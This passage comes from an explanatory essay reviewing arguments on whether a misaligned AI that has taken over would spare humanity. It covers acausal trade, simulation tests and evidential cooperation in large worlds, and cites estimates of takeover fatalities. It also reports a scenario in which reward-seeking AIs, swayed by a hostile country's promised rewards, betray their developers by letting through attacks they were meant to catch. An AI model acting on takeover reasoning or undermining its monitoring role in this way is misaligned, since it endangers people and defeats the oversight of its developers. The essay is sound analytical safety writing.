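Matolcsi is afraid that an AI will kill everyone he loves, and giving up a few planets to prevent that seems well worth it to him. But he worries that a million years after everything turned out well, he might no longer see why he should hand them over, so he wants to promise now.

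One commenter replied that such a promise can't bind anyone, just as an adult will ignore his childhood vow to spend all the money he ever earns on comic books. Matolcsi thinks the adult might well keep the vow if it cost only a hundred-millionth of his money. The commenter answered that people now care little about such a fraction because extra money soon stops being useful to them, whereas future utilitarians could turn all of it into something they value. Another commenter warned that firm commitments are dangerous while nobody understands how to deal with blackmail between distant agents. In the end, Matolcsi promised only to argue for the scheme and help pay for it, unless a serious and so far unknown objection turns up.

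Soares doesn't think a promise is needed. He would pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker without having committed to it, because when he imagines not paying, he imagines dying in the desert. Similarly, he expects some competent civilisations to give up resources on behalf of branches of their own history that went wrong. But he doubts that humans would, since he thinks one big universe is more than twice as good as two small ones. Matolcsi answers that only a few people need to disagree, because if everyone alive today got an equal share of the universe, 80 of them would own a hundred-millionth of it.

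A hundred-millionth is also Matolcsi's upper estimate of what the AI would lose from a year's delay. The AI might turn the whole Earth into a factory to start expanding as fast as possible, and keeping the planet habitable would slow it down. Matolcsi cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts about three galaxies out of reach, or one part in five billion of the reachable universe. Matolcsi's upper estimate is higher because aliens could be expanding towards Earth, which would increase the loss.

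The survivors have to cover this loss at the same rate as before. At q = 10%, covering a year's delay takes at most nine parts in a hundred million of what they own, and Matolcsi thinks people would easily give one part in ten million. At Greenblatt's 0.1%, it takes up to a hundred-thousandth, still far less than the thousandth his aliens would give. At one in ten billion, however, even Ord's lower figure would require twice everything they own, so they could not cover a year's delay, although they could still give up billions of planets.

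Another commenter thinks the main drawback for an AI of sparing people is the risk that they build a second AI or otherwise threaten the first one's victory. Matolcsi accepts that an AI might kill huge numbers of people while it is still taking over, because a reward of a few planets wouldn't make up for losing the universe. But he doesn't see why it would need to hunt down everyone in, say, Argentina once it has taken over.

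### Who is trading

If a surviving civilisation makes the deal, it is unclear whether people on Earth have traded anything. Matolcsi thinks they partly have, because their willingness to make such a deal if they win is evidence that others will make it if they lose. Soares compares this to a child who watches a fireman carry a woman out of a burning building and says he would do the same if he were that big and strong. The child's reasoning may be a little like the fireman's, but the child deserves almost none of the credit for the rescue.

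Matolcsi accepts the comparison if the rescuers are a much more competent civilisation that split off long ago. He rejects it if they are the same people, or their genetic copies, in a luckier branch, because he thinks their decisions are strongly correlated with ours. So the dispute depends partly on when the branches split. Soares thinks the people most like us are the least likely to have survived.

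### Estimates and warnings since 2024

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs take over, about half of all people would die in expectation, with about a 25% chance of extinction. Keeping people alive would probably delay the AIs' expansion by less than a month and lose them well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that they would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and about a 70% chance that they would have one and it would be enough. This motive could come from acausal trade and simulations, but also from the AIs' own preferences or ordinary trade with aliens they meet, and he doesn't estimate how much each contributes. A slight motive would also do little to prevent deaths during the takeover itself.

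A reader who shares many of his intuitions is much less hopeful. They put the chance that people are saved by the AI's own preferences at 1%, by trade with surviving human branches at another 1%, and by dealings with both kinds of aliens at 5–10% combined. The estimate for human branches is based on Soares's argument that if humanity fails here, the surviving branches will be too rare to have much to offer.

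An AI's willingness to respond to distant offers would let survivors bargain for people's lives, but it could also make the AI dangerous before any takeover. In *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?* (2026), Mallen considers AIs that pursue the rewards they get in training. Developers control those rewards, but they cannot stop a hostile country from promising to reward the AI later, or from promising to run many simulated copies of it under different incentives. An AI that took such promises seriously might betray its developers by letting through attacks it was supposed to catch.

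Redwood Research argued in another post in March 2026 that AIs which seek reward only within the current training episode will probably follow CDT. Training selects actions that cause high reward, so it would remove any tendency an AI had to give up reward now for the sake of cooperating with its copies in other episodes. Acausal trade would give these AIs no reason to spare anyone.

A CDT agent might still respond to the possibility that it is in a simulation, and Matolcsi's tests are meant for this case. But Greenblatt suspects that such an agent, if it took simulations seriously, would lose everything it owns to whoever exploited this weakness best. Anyone who wanted to save humanity would then have to bargain with the exploiter instead of the agent.

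## The second reply: correlated decisions can stand in for prediction

Matolcsi's survivors need a superintelligence of their own to find out what a misaligned AI would do. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) would let people cooperate with distant agents without examining any of them. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), Caspar Oesterheld argues that a large enough universe contains agents who think about such cooperation much as we do, and that if we take their values into account, they are more likely to take ours into account.

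### The donation game

Oesterheld adapts one of Hofstadter's games. Twenty players, who know that they think alike about strange problems, must each cooperate or defect without talking to the others. Cooperating gives each of the other nineteen $2, while defecting gives the defector $5. Each player gets $38 if everyone cooperates and $5 if everyone defects. A CDT agent defects, as in the twin dilemma.

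Cooperation can make sense even if the players aren't copies. Let c be a player's acausal influence, which is how much more likely each of the others is to cooperate given that she does. Cooperating then brings her 19 × $2 × c on average and costs her $5, so it pays when c is more than about 13%.

Oesterheld thinks people on Earth are seldom in this position, because they usually have better evidence about one another than their own choices provide. They have no such evidence about distant parts of the universe. He imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering, in a world with little suffering left. She can reduce it by one more unit, or do 100 units of good for agents elsewhere who value things like art and science. An agent elsewhere who cares about art may live in a fascinating world full of misery which that agent could easily relieve. If the two reason alike, each has reason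 to serve the other's values, and both get much more of what they value.

Neither party needs to model the other as an individual. A commenter on *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a list of replies to common objections, notes that in other acausal trades you usually want to verify that your partner is cooperating, but in ECL you don't. So, unlike the keepers in Soares's example, people wouldn't have to tell an honest AI from a traitor. They would still have to guess what distant agents value and how many reason in a similar way.

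ECL also assumes fairly little about decision theory. One commenter on Soares's post hoped that an AI might choose as if it didn't yet know which agent it was, and so look after agents it could have been. Another replied that this requires an extreme form of LDT, whereas ECL arguably needs only a theory, such as EDT or LDT, under which an agent cooperates with an exact copy of itself.

Causal decision theory (CDT) doesn't treat correlation between decisions as a reason to cooperate, and committing in advance helps a CDT agent only a little. The agent could commit to cooperating with copies made of it later, since the commitment would cause those copies to cooperate too. On the many-worlds view, this also applies to its copies in branches that split off after the commitment. But the commitment can't affect a civilisation that survived in another branch, because that branch split off before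 the misaligned AI took over and probably before anyone built it.

### When knowledge gets in the way

In a variant of the donation game, a postal worker whose predictions are almost never wrong reads a player's postcard and tells her that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. Her own choice now gives her hardly any more evidence about theirs, so she has no reason to cooperate. The same would be true if he had told her that they would all cooperate. He tells every player what the others will do, and nearly all of them defect. Each player would have wanted the information, but as a group they would have been much better off without it. Oesterheld calls this "lack of knowledge is evidential power".

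A superintelligence knows far more than people do, so it may have lost more of this power. Finnveden notes in *Implications of ECL* that EDT agents can influence only what they haven't yet learned. An AI that has already seen what people did can't treat its own choice as evidence about their actions.

A player could protect herself by committing to cooperate before she went to the post office. Oesterheld favours a general version of this, in which an agent does what it would have committed to before learning the facts. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a coin and asks you for $100 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the predictor pays you $10,000, but only if you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, committing to pay earns you $4,950 on average. Once you have seen tails, paying loses you $100, so you pay only if you still base your choice on what you knew before the toss.

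Something similar might keep a superintelligence cooperative. Finnveden argues that an EDT agent designing its successor would want the successor to help the agents whose choices were correlated with the original's. The successor could change whom it helped as it learned more about who those agents were, but it wouldn't stop helping them just because its own choices were no longer correlated with theirs. An AI that adopted such a rule while it knew little about people would therefore keep following it as it learned more. But an AI trained on human writing knows a great deal about people before it can adopt any rule.

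### Helping agents who cannot help back

Under ECL, an AI that has taken over the world may still have reason to help the people in it, even though it doesn't need anything from them. Oesterheld argues that we should help agents who can't help us, because our choices may be correlated with those of other agents who can help us but whom we can't help.

But this works only if every participant can be helped by another. If A can help only B and B can help only C, nobody can help A, so A gains nothing from a general practice of helping. B can then expect nothing from A and has no reason to help C. The practice can work if C can help A, or if the chain is infinite and has no first member. Agents should also help only those who cooperate on the same grounds. An AI has no reason of this kind to help people who don't act on ECL and have no counterparts elsewhere who do.

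Influence can also run in a circle. Finnveden, in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, places Alice, Bob and Carol in a ring, where each can pay $1 to send $10 to the person on the right. Before choosing, each usually learns whether that person paid. Alice has seen what Carol did, so she has little influence over her. But Bob, who is on Alice's left and can send her money, hasn't chosen yet. Alice pays Carol because doing so is evidence that Bob will pay Alice.

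So an AI that already knows what people did might still have a reason to help them. Suppose people think their choices influence the AI's, the AI thinks its choices influence those of some aliens, and the aliens think their choices influence people's. The AI should then help people, because doing so is evidence that the aliens will help the AI. If any one of these links is missing, the AI no longer has that reason.

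### How much influence a deal needs

Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* works out when two very different parties can both gain. In its first unequal case, Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, and Bob can send Alice any amount. Each thinks joining the deal makes the other 50 percentage points more likely to join. If the deal has Bob send $2.33, each expects to gain about 17 cents by joining.

He then makes Alice a paperclipper who can produce a paperclip for $6 or a staple for $1. Bob, far away, wants staples, and in his world both cost $6. Alice can therefore make six staples for every paperclip she gives up, while Bob has to give up one staple for each paperclip he makes. Let c be Alice's influence over Bob, d his influence over her, and k the number of paperclips he makes for every six staples she makes. Alice gains if c × k > 1, and Bob gains if d × 6 > k. Some value of k satisfies both conditions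 only if

c × d × 6 > 1

The 6 is the joint gain-to-cost ratio. It is the product of two ratios, one for each side, that divide the value of that side's help to the other by what the helper gives up. If both influences are 0.1, then 0.1 × 0.1 × 6 = 0.06, which is far too low for a trade, because Alice would want more than ten paperclips and Bob would give at most 0.6.

The result changes if there are huge numbers of agents like Alice and like Bob. Alice's own factory is then a negligible part of what she cares about. The main cost of her cooperating is that it makes the other paperclippers more likely to cooperate too, so that they also make fewer paperclips. Suppose her influence over each of them is 0.2, and the same holds among the staple-makers. The cost side of each condition is then multiplied by 0.2, and a deal needs

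(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.2) × 6 = 1.5 > 1

If the two groups are equally large, any exchange rate between two and three paperclips for six staples leaves both better off. If their sizes differ, the rate shifts, but a deal is possible in the same cases. The groups still have to settle on the same rate without talking. Johannes Treutlein examines this bargaining problem in his *Report on modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023). Oesterheld proposes that everyone maximise the same weighted sum of all the cooperators' utility functions, with the weights set so that each gains equally.

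In large worlds, the required gain-to-cost ratio depends on an agent's influence over the other group relative to its influence over its own. If both groups have half as much influence over each other as over their own members, the ratio has to exceed 4. If they have a tenth as much, it has to exceed 100.

Now suppose the paperclippers are superintelligences that have studied the other side so thoroughly that their influence over it is only 0.001. The product falls to 0.015, and the gain-to-cost ratio would have to exceed 400. If they had studied one another just as thoroughly, so that their influence over their own kind had also fallen, to 0.002, the product would be back at 1.5. So an AI's knowledge hurts the prospects for trade most when it knows the other side much better than its own kind. An AI on Earth would be in that position if it had met billions of people and no other superintelligence.

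### Whether AIs reason enough like people

Finnveden describes the decisions of a human and an AI abstractly enough that they are similar, even if the human is writing an essay and the AI is dismantling a planet. Each can decide whether to adopt a general procedure of looking for a set of policies that would leave everyone better off than if they all pursued only their own values, and then following its own part. The argument for this procedure isn't specific to anyone's goals or circumstances, so if it convinces a human, that is some evidence that it will convince a paperclipper.

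Finnveden is nevertheless unsure that this extends to misaligned AIs. Their minds and the decisions they face probably differ from ours more than those of evolved aliens do. In *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, he says the case for cooperating with them is weaker than the case for cooperating with evolved civilisations, though he might change his mind on reflection.

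Even among evolved civilisations, he guesses that we have about a third as much influence over those that don't share our values as over those that do, and he says he feels "pretty clueless". Among other sources, he cites a wager in favour of assuming higher correlations, since our choices matter more if many agents are correlated with us. A reader replied that the wager supports assuming correlation with agents who aren't exact copies of us, but that those agents may still share our values. In that case, we could just as well pursue our own values.

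DiGiovanni (2025) makes the same point in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*. He doubts that ECL should guide what humans and early AIs do or, probably, what advanced superintelligences do. He sketches a model of decision-making in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. If he is right, the gap in influence between groups is wide. Finnveden's formula multiplies the gaps on the two sides, so if each were twentyfold, the gain-to-cost ratio would again have to exceed 400.

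### Guesses about other agents' guesses

Nobody can measure these influences. Oesterheld points out that calling decisions correlated makes sense only if probabilities are degrees of belief. If two similar agents made the same choice over and over, a record of their choices would show no correlation, because neither agent's choice varied. So if people believe that their choices are evidence about an AI's, and the AI disagrees, no experiment will settle who is right.

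If the AIs consider every correlation ten times weaker than people do, including those among AIs, Finnveden's product stays the same, so the disagreement is harmless. But an AI that thinks its decisions are correlated with other AIs' decisions and not with people's will reject a deal that people think is fair.

His procedure also brings back some of the modelling that ECL seemed to avoid. To find a deal that everyone will accept, people would have to estimate how much influence a superintelligence thinks it has over them, and the superintelligence would have to estimate how much influence people think they have over it. Finnveden asks whether the procedure still works when everyone is making wild guesses about beliefs about beliefs. He is optimistic that considerable uncertainty wouldn't ruin cooperation, but he expects it to make fair deals harder to find.

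Oesterheld suggests a simpler rule that avoids most of these guesses, which is to help other agents' values whenever this benefits them much more than it sets back one's own. The rule requires a rough idea of what others value, but not of what they believe about us. It doesn't specify how much to give. Finnveden also leaves open whether following a rough version of the procedure gives a person any evidence that more sophisticated agents will follow their own versions, since those agents may change the procedure a great deal on reflection.

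Another difficulty is that cooperation among some agents can harm others. In one of Finnveden's games, two players can each pay $1 to press a button that takes $1 from a third player and gives $3 to their partner. If both press, they gain $2 each and the third player loses $2. The third player can also pay $1 to give the two of them $1 each. If all three cooperate, their total gain is $3, which isn't enough to give the pair $2 each without the third player losing money. So the pair do better to cooperate only with each other, while the third player would prefer that nobody cooperated. Humans could be the third player if AIs cooperated with one another, much as Yudkowsky expects his twenty superintelligences to do.

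### Whether ECL would save anyone

None of these writers concludes from ECL that a misaligned AI on Earth would spare humanity. Finnveden comes closest in *Implications of ECL*, where he suggests that an AI persuaded by ECL might give people a utopia the size of a solar system instead of killing them. But he adds the condition that some distant agents must want AIs to preserve civilisations like ours more than they want other things the AI could do with the same resources. Distant utilitarians, for instance, might prefer that the AI fill the solar system with happy minds of its own design.

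Matolcsi's survivors would meet the condition, and their gain-to-cost ratio could be very high. Suppose an AI gives up one planet by sparing people, and the survivors can turn their own planets into paperclips as efficiently as the AI can. The joint ratio is then the number of planets the survivors would give up to save one inhabited Earth. A ratio above 400 seems hard to reach with paperclips and staples, but people who would give up a thousand planets to save everyone alive today would exceed it. If the AI sees no correlation between its choices and theirs, however, no ratio is high enough, because its influence is then zero.

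The AI must also care about what happens beyond its reach. *Cooperating with aliens and distant AGIs* introduces ECL, and one of its authors conceded to a reader that ECL has less bearing on what people should do if they care little about distant events. The same goes for AIs. Finnveden doesn't assume that misaligned AIs would care about the whole universe or accept ECL by default.

Most of the practical advice concerns other people's and aliens' values. Oesterheld recommends promoting cooperation and moral reflection, and ensuring that our descendants, who will know more about what distant agents want, adopt ECL. Finnveden estimates that cooperating with distant aliens makes it roughly 1.5 to 10 times as important to get misaligned AIs to treat other civilisations well, for example by not making the AIs spiteful or unwilling to compromise. He doesn't think ECL makes work on alignment much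 less valuable.

He also lists making a misaligned AI sympathetic to ECL as something people could try, and this measure bears most directly on whether the AI would spare people. But he suggests elsewhere that it may be better to keep early AIs from thinking about these topics until both they and we are more competent, because early AIs could make rash commitments or learn too much too soon.
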